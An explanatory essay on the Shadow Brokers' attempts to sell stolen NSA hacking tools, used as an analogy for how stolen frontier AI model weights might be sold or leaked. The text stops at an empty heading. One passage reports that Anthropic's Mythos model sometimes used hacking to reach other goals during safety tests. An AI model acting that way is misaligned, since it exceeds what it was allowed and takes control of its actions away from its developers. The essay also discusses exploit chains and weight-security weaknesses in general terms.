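# The Shadow Brokers auction of stolen NSA hacking tools and what it suggests about stolen AI model weights

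## What was stolen, and why it is compared with model weights

The Shadow Brokers were a hacker group that appeared in August 2016 and offered to auction hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Nobody has publicly established who they were. Almost no one paid, and in April 2017 the group published the most powerful of the tools for free. Other attackers soon built them into WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that did billions of dollars of damage.

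The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI companies now keep secrets in a similar form. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Someone who stole a leading model's weights would have a valuable file but no obvious place to sell it, and the Shadow Brokers were in roughly the same position in 2016.

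### Exploits, patches and worms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, like a flaw in a popular front-door lock that lets someone open it with a hairpin bent to the right shape. An *exploit* is code that uses a vulnerability to make a computer do what the attacker wants, and corresponds to the hairpin. A vulnerability is a *zero-day* while the software's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. People also use the word for an exploit that uses such a vulnerability. A *patch* is an update that removes the vulnerability, like a new cylinder for the lock, and it protects only those who install it. A *worm* is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human help, like a burglar's machine that opens a door with the hairpin, builds copies of itself inside and sends them to try other doors.

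### The Equation Group and its tools

In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab described a hacking team that had been active since at least 2001, and documented some 500 infections in at least 42 countries. Kaspersky named the team the Equation Group because of its heavy use of encryption. Some of the team's software rewrote the built-in code of hard drives, so it survived even if the owner wiped the disk. Kaspersky did not name a government, but the security industry widely identifies the Equation Group with the NSA, specifically its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. When the Shadow Brokers posted their first files, Kaspersky found that they programmed a cipher in the same unusual way as earlier Equation Group software. Journalists found further confirmation in documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked in 2013.

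Those first files held exploits for firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Fortune (2016) listed products from Cisco, Juniper Networks, Fortinet and the Chinese firm Topsec among the targets. The latest changes to the files appeared to date from 2013, but one exploit for Cisco firewalls, EXTRABACON, was still a zero-day when the group released it three years later.

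The Shadow Brokers released the tools for Microsoft Windows in April 2017. The best known, EternalBlue, used a memory bug in Windows network file sharing to let an attacker run code on a distant machine. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of faulty software, the NSA had kept this vulnerability to itself for more than five years.

An exploit only gets an attacker into a machine, so the collection also contained implants, programs that the attacker leaves there to keep access. EternalBlue placed a small backdoor called DoublePulsar in the machine's memory. The attacker could then use DoublePulsar to install a fuller implant, PeddleCheap, and control the machine from a program called DanderSpritz. Anyone who downloaded the release got a working kit, with much of the engineering already done.

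The whole affair, from the first post to NotPetya, took less than eleven months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers release firewall tools as a sample and invite bids for a further, encrypted file |
| 31 October 2016 | The group publishes a list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly broken into |
| January 2017 | The group announces that it is leaving the scene |
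| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a patch for the vulnerability behind EternalBlue |
| 8 April 2017 | The group gives away the password to encrypted files from the previous year |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes the Windows tools, EternalBlue among them, for free |
| May 2017 | WannaCry spreads with the help of EternalBlue |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, which also uses EternalBlue, strikes Ukraine and then companies worldwide |

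Microsoft released the patch in March, after the NSA had warned it in February. So EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day by the time the public could download it, and the worms spread through machines whose owners had not updated them.

### What model weights are and why developers guard them

A language model turns text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next piece of text. The layout of this calculation is the model's architecture, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly, using an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions become good. The trained model's abilities come from the final values of its weights.

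Producing those values costs far more than using them. In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 11 trillion words. Those figures are for older models. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, put the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

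A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to pay for training. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief might infer from their structure. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, calls possession of the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself".

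A stolen copy is also outside the developer's control. Companies normally let customers send requests to a model on the company's own machines, where staff can watch for abuse and cut off an account. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND study's first author, points out that this monitoring doesn't reach someone who runs the model independently. With some further training, the thief can also remove the refusals that developers train into a model. Stolen weights have no equivalent of the new lock cylinder, because nobody can recall copies once they are in circulation, as Bengio and colleagues note of models whose developers publish the weights deliberately.

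Developers therefore have a commercial reason to guard weights and, as models become more dangerous, a public-safety one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists ten protective measures in its risk report of August 2026, including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that these measures are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic believes no leading developer can yet stop attackers that capable. Exploits like those the NSA lost are therefore among the tools a state would use to steal weights.

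Insider theft is hard to prevent partly because small individual risks add up. Nevo imagines a company where 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not stealing them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo chose the 98% for illustration, and the calculation assumes that each employee decides independently, but it explains why RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access.

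### The argument from the Shadow Brokers to model weights

The comparison rests on features that the NSA's hacking tools and AI model weights appear to share. Both are expensive secrets in a form that anyone can copy, both are dangerous in the wrong hands, and both are hard to sell openly. If those features explain why the NSA's tools found no buyers, ended up on the internet for free and then did great damage, the same might happen to stolen weights. The inference would not hold if events were driven instead by something peculiar to exploits or to the Shadow Brokers' own motives, as they may have been.

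The strongest similarity between the stolen tools and model weights is that both can be copied. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and more than one party can take it. *Software is infrastructure* cites a finding by the security company Symantec that Chinese groups had obtained the EternalBlue vulnerability, and possibly parts of the NSA's toolkit, by February 2016, half a year before the Shadow Brokers appeared. But the weights of a leading model are thousands of times larger than the leaked exploits, running to terabytes rather than about one gigabyte, and RAND expects their size to make theft easier to detect or prevent.

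Whether stolen weights would be as dangerous as the stolen NSA tools depends on the model. Weights that can do little harm are worth stealing mainly for money. But in April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that it gave access only to a small group of technology companies. Someone who stole Mythos's weights could use them to produce new exploits, whereas the Shadow Brokers had a fixed stock of old ones.

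The claim that weights are hard to sell has the weakest support. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves would not profit from selling the public access to a stolen model, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a model that was not previously on public sale and offers the best performance for its price. A restricted model like Mythos could meet at least the first of those conditions. His argument also concerns selling access to a model, rather than selling the file itself to one buyer. There is no public record of anyone attempting such a sale with a leading model's weights.

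Few writers on advanced AI refer explicitly to the Shadow Brokers, and those who do make a more limited point. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), reports a warning from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Chaudhry sees a "governance gap" because AI systems are entering offensive cyber operations faster than policymakers can write rules for them. Nolan then adds, as her own example, that the Shadow Brokers case shows hacking tools developed for governments have reached bad actors before. She mentions neither the auction nor the theft of weights, and compares Mythos with the older tools as secret hacking capabilities that might escape control. She also distinguishes them, because a person had to decide to use the older tools, whereas Mythos in safety tests sometimes used hacking to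 reach some other goal, in ways that surprised Anthropic.

Tables for breaking encryption are a closer structural match to model weights. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses the Shadow Brokers to argue that the NSA could lose such tables. Many computers agree on secret keys by the Diffie-Hellman method, which relies on a large prime number, and a great many of them use the same few primes. An agency that performs one huge calculation for a given prime can store the result and then break connections that use that prime with little further computation. The *Primer* estimates that tables for ten primes, which the NSA may or may not have computed, would take up 60 terabytes, and it considers a leak by a single person plausible. Like weights, such tables would store the result of an enormous computation in a file that takes little computation to use. The *Primer* does not extend the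 point to AI.

### The record on theft of frontier weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, and none appears to have been confirmed since.

RAND counted at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had been sharing its weights with approved researchers when a copy appeared online, so no one needed to break into the company to get them.

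Unauthorised use of a model is also different from theft of its weights. Contractors at outside vendors gained access to Mythos in April 2026 but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called unauthorised access to Mythos a "minor hiccup" compared with the theft of its weights, in comments carried by Enterprise Security Tech. He added that such a theft had already happened "in part", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. This stretches the meaning of "theft", since distillation trains one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities and requires no access to the weights. A warning that the NSA and two other American agencies issued in September 2026 also concerned distillation rather than stolen weights.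 The agencies accused six firms based in China of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Although no thefts of model weights have been confirmed, some may have happened. A developer might not notice that someone had copied its weights, or might notice and keep quiet, and a thief who wanted the model for private use would have no reason to announce it. The Shadow Brokers' firewall tools seem to have left the NSA's control around 2013, but the public only learned of it in August 2016, because whoever held the files decided to advertise them.

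## The sales attempts of 2016 and 2017 and what they earned

From their first advertisement in August 2016, the Shadow Brokers spent fourteen months trying to sell the NSA's tools through an auction, a crowdfunding campaign, an online shop and a monthly subscription. Someone holding stolen model weights could try to sell them in much the same ways.

The group's earnings are easiest to establish for the auction and the crowdfunding, because both used a single bitcoin address. Bitcoin transfers are recorded on a public ledger, so anyone could look up what the address had received. The record is less complete for the shop and the subscription, because the group gave out payment details for the shop privately and ran the subscription in currencies whose transfers are harder to trace.

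| Date | Format | Asked | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Auction of the password to an encrypted file | The highest bid, plus a further public release if bids totalled 1 million bitcoin ($568 million) | About $24 by 16 August, 1.6 bitcoin by 17 August, 1.76 bitcoin (about $1,100) by early October |
| October 2016 | Crowdfunding to publish the same password | 10,000 bitcoin ($6.3 million) | Just over 2 bitcoin (about $1,400) by 31 October, including the auction bids |
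| December 2016 | Direct sale of single tools | 1 to 100 bitcoin each, or 1,000 bitcoin ($780,000) for everything | No known sales, though about $9,000 from an unknown sender reached the auction address on 4 January |
| January 2017 | Direct sale of Windows tools | 10 to 250 bitcoin each, or about $680,000 for the set | No known sales |
| January 2017 | Standing offer on the group's departure | 10,000 bitcoin | Nobody met it; the auction address held 10.5 bitcoin ($24,000) in late May |
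| June to October 2017 | Monthly subscription | 100 Zcash (about $22,000) or 500 Monero for June, rising to 500 Zcash or 2,000 Monero for August | At least one payment of 500 Monero (about $22,000); up to $88,000 in Monero by early August; Zcash receipts unknown |

### The auction

The Shadow Brokers announced the sale on Saturday 13 August 2016, on the code-sharing site GitHub and elsewhere, and released two sets of files. Anyone could open the first set, the firewall tools, which served as proof that the group had the Equation Group's work. The second set was encrypted, and the winning bidder would receive its password. According to the technology site Motherboard, the group addressed the announcement to "government sponsors of cyber warfare and those who profit from it".

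Buyers bid by sending bitcoin to the group's address. The highest bidder would get the password, and the group would keep all the bids, making this an all-pay auction. The group said so openly in its announcement, which NPR quoted: "Sorry lose bidding war lose bitcoin and files. Lose Lose. Bid to win!" Someone who bid $50,000 and was outbid at $60,000 would lose the $50,000 and receive nothing.

The auction had no closing date either. Hackett (2016), in *Hackers Have Allegedly Stolen NSA-Linked ‘Cyber Weapons’ and Are Auctioning Them Off*, reported that the group would end the bidding "when we feel it is time to end". The leading bidder couldn't tell whether they had won or someone would outbid them the following week. They had also paid in advance, with only the group's word that the password would follow.

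The group also promised that if the bids totaled 1 million bitcoin, about $568 million at the time, it would publish more Equation Group files of the same quality, unencrypted and free to everyone. Brave New Coin's *Hackers auction NSA cyber weapons for bitcoin* noted that only 15.8 million bitcoin existed, so the group was asking for more than 6% of the supply.

Hackett reported that the address had received about $24 by the early hours of 16 August. NPR found 1.6 bitcoin there, worth less than $1,000, on the afternoon of 17 August. Seven weeks later, Security Affairs reported a total of only 1.76 bitcoin, or roughly $1,100. About nine-tenths of the auction's takings had therefore arrived within five days of the announcement.

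By then the sample had persuaded most specialists that the files were genuine, but some were unimpressed. Matt Suiche, a security researcher who analysed the code, told NPR that the tools were complete but not especially significant, and that they would be disappointing if they were the best the group had.

### Crowdfunding the password

In early October the group complained that nobody was bidding. SiliconANGLE's *The Shadow Brokers is now crowdfunding release of NSA hacking tools* (2016) quoted a post in which the group denied any interest in fame and said it was selling to make money. About two weeks later it called off the auction and said there was no winner, so the bidders received nothing for their 1.76 bitcoin.

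The group offered instead to publish the password for everyone once the same address had received 10,000 bitcoin, a hundredth of the sum it had named in August. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons* valued the 10,000 bitcoin at $6.3 million. Contributors would get the same files as people who had paid nothing, whereas the winner of the auction would have had them alone, at least at first.

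On 31 October the group tried to revive interest with another free release, a list of servers that the Equation Group had supposedly broken into. The password to open the list was "payus". *NSA-Hacking 'Shadow Brokers' Reveal Spy-Penetrated Networks* (Hackett, 2016) reported that the address had by then received just over 2 bitcoin from 69 payments, an average of about $20 each. Hackett called these payments auction bids, although the group had cancelled the auction two weeks before. Because the auction and the crowdfunding used the same address, outsiders couldn't tell which offer each payment was for, but the crowdfunding can't have added more than a few hundred dollars to what the auction had raised.

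Nobody ever came close to buying this password. In April 2017 the group gave it away.

### Direct sales and a farewell

In December 2016 the group offered the tools for sale individually on ZeroNet, a network that hosts websites on its users' computers. It listed them under code names such as ENVOYTOMATO and EGGBASKET, labelled each by type, such as exploit or implant, and included screenshots and files to inspect. SecurityWeek's *“Shadow Brokers” Put NSA Exploits Up for Direct Sale* gave the prices as 1 to 100 bitcoin per tool (about $780 to $78,000), or 1,000 bitcoin for everything. The price for the full collection was a tenth of what the group was asking the crowd to pay for a password.

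A customer emailed the group, received a bitcoin address, and paid up front, as in the auction. The group was then supposed to send a link to the files and a password to decrypt them. Because the group sent the address by email, it could have differed from the public one journalists were watching, so a sale could have gone unnoticed. But no buyer has come forward, and the group soon complained about its results.

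CyberScoop's *Someone bid $9,000 worth of bitcoin for supposed NSA exploits* (2017) reported that on 4 January 2017 someone sent the public address about $9,000 in bitcoin, by far the largest sum it had received. The sender may have meant it as a late bid, a contribution or a purchase. The payment was roughly eight bitcoin, most of the 10.5 that the address received in total.

A few days later the group advertised a new set of tools, this time for Windows. Single items cost between 10 and 250 bitcoin (about $9,000 to $228,000), and the whole set about $680,000, according to Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Offers Database of Windows Exploits for Sale* (2017). Jake Williams, founder of the security company Rendition InfoSec, studied a screenshot of the price list. He thought the set might include a zero-day for Windows file sharing, the part of the system that EternalBlue attacks, because the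 price was far too high for an exploit of a known vulnerability. Another item appeared to let an attacker edit the logs that investigators use to reconstruct a break-in. But Williams pointed out that the group had offered no tools as proof this time. Buyers had to rely on names, version numbers and the group's record.

Within days the group announced that it was leaving. In its farewell message, it said the business was too risky for what it brought in and that the earlier free releases had been marketing, according to SecurityWeek's *Shadow Brokers “Retire” Awaiting Offer of 10,000 Bitcoins for Cache of Exploits*. The group left behind 58 free Windows tools, all of which Kaspersky's antivirus software could already detect. It also offered to come back at any time for 10,000 bitcoin, then about $8 million. iTnews' *The Shadow Brokers call it quits, release free Windows hacks* adds that the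 money would buy the passwords to both the Linux and the Windows exploits. Nobody paid, and in April the group published the Windows tools for free.

On 29 May 2017 whoever controlled the public address emptied it for the first time. VICE's *Follow the Bitcoin From the Shadow Brokers NSA Hacking Tool Auction* reported that it held 10.5 bitcoin, then worth about $24,000, and that the money moved through a series of other addresses in ever smaller amounts, possibly to hide where it was going. According to Softpedia (2017), Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure, who had set an alarm on the address, thought the move was risky for so little money because it could help investigators identify the group. The payments had been worth about $10,000 when they arrived, so more than half of the $24,000 came from the rise in bitcoin's price.

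### The monthly subscription

On 16 May, four days after WannaCry began to spread, the group announced a monthly service that it compared to a wine club. Paying members would receive a batch of files that nobody else got. The group suggested these might include exploits for browsers, routers, phones and Windows 10, and data stolen from banks and from the nuclear and missile programmes of Russia, China, Iran or North Korea.

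The group published its terms on 30 May. A subscriber had to send 100 Zcash, a digital currency with stronger privacy than bitcoin, during June. The group would then email all subscribers a link and a password between 1 and 17 July. Fortune's *Well-Known Hacking Group Threatens to Sell More Hacking Tools* (2017) put the price at more than $22,000 and reported that the group hadn't yet decided what the batch would contain. So subscribers would be paying for unspecified goods, in some cases more than six weeks ahead. The group told anyone who cared about losing $20,000 that the service wasn't for them, according to The Washington Times (2017). The group named hackers, security companies, equipment makers and governments as its intended customers.

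In a signed message on 2 June, *TheShadowBrokers Monthly Dump Service* (2017), the group began accepting a second privacy-focused currency, Monero, and set the price at 500 Monero. At the end of the month it claimed to have "many many subscribers", as SecurityWeek reported, and doubled the price for July to 200 Zcash or 1,000 Monero. SiliconANGLE's *Shadow Brokers demands more money for new NSA exploit releases* (2017) valued 200 Zcash at $65,000 and 1,000 Monero at $46,000. For August the group asked for 500 Zcash or 2,000 Monero. The security firm Tarlogic also lists a "VIP service" at 400 Zcash, about $135,000, which bought temporary direct contact with the group but did not guarantee any particular tool.

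In September the group promised two batches a month, stopped taking Monero and put the earlier batches back on sale. It uploaded encrypted files for August to November, along with one unencrypted document, the manual for UNITEDRAKE, an NSA program that monitors Windows computers an attacker has already broken into. BetaNews' *TheShadowBrokers group returns with NSA UNITEDRAKE hacking malware and promises more leaks* (2017) reported that observers saw the manual as a way to reassure potential subscribers. The free firewall tools had served the same purpose for the auction, but unlike them, the manual can't be used to attack anyone.

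Accounts of the September prices differ. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers are back teasing new leaks* reported a demand for 16,000 Zcash, nearly $4 million. *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (2018), a study of how much privacy the currency provides, lists prices of 100, 200 and 500 Zcash. The price list covered both old and future batches, so the figures may refer to different items. In its last post, in October, the group set the price of all later batches at 500 Zcash.

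### The researchers who tried to subscribe

The subscription created a dilemma for people who defend computers. WannaCry had just spread using one of the group's exploits, and for about $22,000 a defender could apparently see the next ones. Matthew Hickey, co-founder of the British security company Hacker House, and a researcher known as x0rz opened a page on Patreon, a site for regular donations, to raise $25,000 a month. They planned to buy the files and have the affected companies patch the vulnerabilities, according to Threatpost (2017). Small firms and individual researchers who couldn't afford a subscription could pool their money to share one.

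Hickey argued for paying by asking whether it was better for everyone to know about a tool or for only one's adversaries to have it. He told reporters that the price was small if it prevented another WannaCry. But Naked Security's *Hackers shelve crowdfunding drive for Shadow Brokers exploits* recorded that he accepted that paying criminals would send the wrong message, and that some of his colleagues thought the idea terrible. The purchase wouldn't have kept the tools from anyone else, because the group planned to send every subscriber the same email. At best, software makers could have started on patches as soon as attackers started on their attacks.

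Motherboard's *Hackers Are Crowdfunding Cryptocurrency to Buy Alleged NSA Exploits* reported that the campaign had 11 backers and just over $1,200. The campaign reached about a tenth of its goal on the first day. Hickey and x0rz cancelled it after 48 hours, on 1 June, when it was still more than $20,000 short. Hickey explained in a statement that giving the money to the Shadow Brokers would have exposed them to "some form of legal complications".

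### Who paid for the subscription

Monero hides the amount of each payment, and subscriptions should have been nearly impossible to trace. But the group needed an email address from each customer, and it mistakenly told those paying in Monero to put theirs in the payment ID field, which it described as almost the same as Zcash's encrypted memo. Monero payment IDs of the length the group required are unencrypted, and anyone can read them on the public ledger.

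A pseudonymous researcher, wh1sks, examined every Monero transaction from June 2017 and published the results in *TheShadowBrokers may have received up to 1500 Monero*. Four payment IDs that month contained an email address, compared with none in May. One was test@test.com, used the day before the group announced that it would take Monero, and wh1sks thought the group was probably testing its own instructions. The other three appeared to come from customers, and one of them contained a quotation from the Shadow Brokers. If each customer paid the full 500 Monero, the group earned 1,500, or about $66,000. This was an upper limit because the ledger didn't show whether they had sent 500 Monero or a tiny fraction of one as a prank. Motherboard reported that by early August wh1sks had found five subscribers and raised the limit to $88,000.

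At least one payment was real. In July a customer calling themselves fsyourmoms complained publicly that the group had ripped them off by sending a single tool that seemed old and wasn't an exploit. They published the secret key to their transaction as evidence. *Cryptographic proof that one of TheShadowBrokers' Monthly Dump Service customers left them negative feedback* (2017) explains how anyone could use the key to check that 500 Monero had gone to the group's address. The check doesn't show who sent the money. The customer's pseudonym echoes an insult in the group's message of 2 June. According to IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers have allegedly already made nearly $90,000*, wh1sks considered it plausible that the group had sent itself some Monero to appear to have sales. It would be odd, though, for a seller to invent a customer who warns others that the goods are poor.

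The Zcash payments are harder to estimate. Zcash has ordinary addresses, which are public, and a "shielded pool", where encryption hides the sender, recipient and amount. Subscribers had to pay through the pool, but outsiders can still see deposits into it. The Zcash study therefore searched for deposits that matched the subscription prices. It ignored addresses with more than 250 transactions and those that had previously taken money out of the pool, on the assumption that subscribers would use Zcash only to subscribe. It also grouped addresses that seemed to belong to the same user, and required that the user's deposits for the month add up to within 1 Zcash of a subscription price.

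The search found 24 matches up to January 2018, only one of them from before the group first asked for Zcash. The researchers judged that match to be a probable coincidence, along with three deposits of 200 or 400 Zcash made before the group had announced those prices. Ten matches date from October 2017 or later and could be either sales of old batches or more coincidences. The search found none in September 2017, the month the group stopped accepting anything but Zcash.

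One user stands out because they put exactly 100 Zcash into the pool in June, 200 in July and 500 in August, the subscription prices for those months. This person was new to Zcash and got most of their money from the exchange Bitfinex. At the dollar values reported at the time, the deposits were worth about $180,000, more than seven times what the auction address held when the group emptied it. The researchers don't present this as proof, because the pool hides where the money went next and they couldn't measure how often their criteria would identify the wrong people. But it would be quite a coincidence for someone who wasn't subscribing to deposit the correct amount three months in a row.

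The usual claim that almost nobody paid is well supported for the auction and the crowdfunding but less certain for the subscription. By the summer of 2017 the group may have had a handful of customers who each paid tens of thousands of dollars for files they hadn't seen. Even then, it would have earned only a small fraction of the $6.3 million it had wanted for a single password.

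## Why buyers would not pay for the stolen tools

Anyone could have taken the lead in the August 2016 auction for less than $1,000. On 16 August the security company Sophos (2016) found a single payment of 1.5 bitcoin, about $850, at the group's address. The other 68 payments up to the end of October came to about half a bitcoin, or roughly $5 each. The winner would be whoever had sent the most in total, so bidders could add to their earlier payments, but nobody passed the $850. Yet Goddijn (2016) reports in *Shadow Brokers Back From The Shadows* that by October the group was claiming that experts valued its firewall tools alone at $1 million.

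Some of the buyers' reluctance came from the way the Shadow Brokers ran the sale, but anyone who tries to sell a secret faces much of the same reluctance. Economists had described the main problems decades earlier. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had worked at the NSA for five years, ran into them when he tried to sell exploits legally. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes two of his attempts, one of which failed. He had advantages that the Shadow Brokers lacked, since he used his own name, hadn't stolen anything and knew people in government.

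### Judging tools unseen

Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it and no longer need to pay. Legal protection can solve this problem, at least partly. An inventor can show a patented design to a manufacturer because the law forbids the manufacturer to use it without permission, but a thief has no such protection. Arrow suggested that buyers might instead go by the average value of similar information in the past, but nobody had a record of past prices for stolen NSA tools.

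Even demonstrating an exploit can give it away. Miller explains that if the seller attacks their own computer, the buyer can't tell whether the seller has rigged it. If the seller attacks the buyer's computer, the buyer can record the incoming data and reconstruct the exploit. He proposes that the two meet in person. The buyer brings the software on discs and installs it on the seller's hardware. The seller then attacks that machine over a direct cable and takes it home. The Shadow Brokers, who were hiding from the NSA, could hardly have agreed to such a meeting.

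A seller's description can also reveal too much. Miller imagines a seller who advertises a flaw in a particular file-transfer program and mentions that it involves a certain kind of memory error and can be exploited without logging in. A skilled buyer would only have to search the small part of the program that runs before login, and might find the flaw without paying.

Miller himself handed over an exploit before he was paid. In August 2006 a government buyer verbally agreed to pay $80,000 for his exploit for a common Linux program, provided that it worked on a particular version of Linux. He gave them the exploit the next day. Two weeks later they were still testing it, and Miller was getting nervous. He publicly posted a hash of the exploit, a short code computed from the file. This would let him prove later that he had the exploit by that date without revealing what it was, but it couldn't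 make anyone pay him. He then accepted a lower price of $50,000, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and received the money four weeks after handing over the file.

The Shadow Brokers tried to get around the inspection problem by giving away a sample, which was around 60% of their files by their own account, as IBTimes UK reported. The sample was good evidence of where the files came from, but weak evidence of what the rest were worth. The list of tools for direct sale in December was more informative. Goddijn relays an analysis by the security company Hacker House, which thought that several of the listed tools attacked unknown vulnerabilities, with a heavy focus on the server operating system Solaris. However, Hacker House was judging from the list rather than the tools themselves.

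Buyers who can't inspect goods will offer less for all of them, including the good ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed with used cars how this can stop trade altogether. Suppose cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. Every car could then be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so all cars sell at the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better remaining cars then refuse to sell. At any price, the average car for sale is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no one buys.

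Hacking tools vary in quality at least as much as cars do. An exploit may have stopped working since the thief copied it, and the most recent files in the sample were three years old. Motherboard gave this as one reason for the lack of bids. Buyers also had to ask why the group was selling. eWeek's *Shadow Brokers' Claim of NSA Server Breach Hard to Verify* argued that if the group had been able to use the tools, it would have done so already. Schneier (2017) writes in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* that a government with the tools could use them to detect NSA hacking at home and to attack other countries, as long as they stayed secret. A capable owner would therefore tend to keep the best tools, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's example.

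This suspicion may have led buyers to miss a bargain. The Windows tools on the January 2017 price list probably included EternalBlue, one of the most powerful exploits ever to become public, but no one is known to have bought them.

Akerlof's model explains low offers better than it explains the absence of offers. His market collapses because the owners of good cars can keep driving them rather than sell them cheaply. A thief who couldn't use the tools had little reason to hold out for their full value, so the group and buyers might still have agreed on a low price. But neither side had much information for setting one. In 2007, Miller collected price estimates for exploits and concluded that a fair price for a flaw in Internet Explorer could be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000.

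### Exclusivity and delivery

Exploits are worth most to someone who has them alone. McKinney writes in *Vulnerability Bazaar* (2007) that vulnerabilities are most valuable while very few people know about them. Every additional user makes it more likely that a victim will notice an attack and report the vulnerability to the software's maker.

But a seller can't prove they kept no copy. Miller notes that the highest prices go to sellers who give up all rights to an exploit, although they can't give up their knowledge of it. A contract can require a refund if the seller resells the exploit, but the buyer would struggle to prove the resale. Miller quotes Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought vulnerabilities on these terms: "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not." Buyers are also a risk to the seller because, as Arrow observed, a single purchaser can reproduce information at almost no cost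 and destroy the seller's monopoly.

The Shadow Brokers couldn't have offered exclusivity even if they had been honest. The NSA still had the originals, and the group had no way of knowing who else had taken copies. Chinese hackers apparently had the EternalBlue vulnerability months before the auction began. The crowdfunding campaign then gave up on exclusivity, which removed the main reason for an attacker to pay.

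The buyer also had to trust the group to send anything. When strangers trade, one side has to pay or deliver first, unless a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, which is called escrow. The Shadow Brokers insisted that the buyer pay first. In the announcement's question-and-answer section, which Sophos quotes, the group's answer to why anyone should trust it was "No trust, risk". By October it was also answering questions about why it didn't use escrow or give refunds.

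An auction was a plausible way to sell an exploit. In 2005 a researcher listed a Microsoft Excel vulnerability on eBay, and bidding had reached about $1,200 when the listing came down. Miller thought that a specialised auction site could help sellers find a fair price if it kept records of past deals, checked the goods and offered escrow. Even then, the lawyer Jennifer Granick told him that running one would be risky, because an aggressive prosecutor might go after the site's owner if a customer used a purchase to commit a crime.

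Sellers can make up for some of this with a reputation. Akerlof's examples of ways to reassure buyers include guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which customers can punish by not coming back. Miller found that mutual acquaintances also helped, because they gave his buyer some reason to believe that he wouldn't resell the exploit. The Shadow Brokers had no satisfied customers, and their name gave buyers no one to hold to account. According to eWeek's *Hacking Group 'ShadowBrokers' Release NSA Exploits, Then Go Dark*, many researchers took the chaotic announcement and enormous price as signs that the group wasn't serious about selling.

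### Patches and the cost of publicity

Exploits can lose most of their value overnight, which is why Miller's second sale failed. An acquaintance found a vulnerability in Microsoft PowerPoint on 20 January 2007, and Miller helped make it saleable. He didn't know whom to contact or what to charge. Offers started at $5,000, and he eventually agreed on $12,000 with a security company. Before they could complete the sale, he learned that Microsoft had patched the vulnerability on 13 February, 24 days after its discovery. Another broker told him that sales to the best-paying buyers usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four.

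Miller could at least keep quiet while he looked for a buyer, but the Shadow Brokers advertised publicly, which alerted the companies whose products the tools could attack. SiliconANGLE reported that Cisco issued a security warning about EXTRABACON, the firewall exploit in the free sample. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, released software that let customers check their firewalls for tampering.

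Manufacturers couldn't read the encrypted files to learn which vulnerabilities to patch. But the NSA knew what tools it had written and could warn the manufacturers, as it warned Microsoft. A buyer who paid the full $680,000 for the Windows tools in January 2017 would have had only about two months to use EternalBlue before Microsoft released the patch. An ordinary exploit seller doesn't face this problem, because no previous owner is following the sale and helping to fix the vulnerabilities.

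A vulnerability can still have value after it is patched, though Miller calls it worthless. A criminal who doesn't care which computers he infects can still use an old exploit, as WannaCry showed. But a spy who wants to enter one well-maintained network may not be able to, and spies were the ones who could afford the Shadow Brokers' prices.

### Exposure

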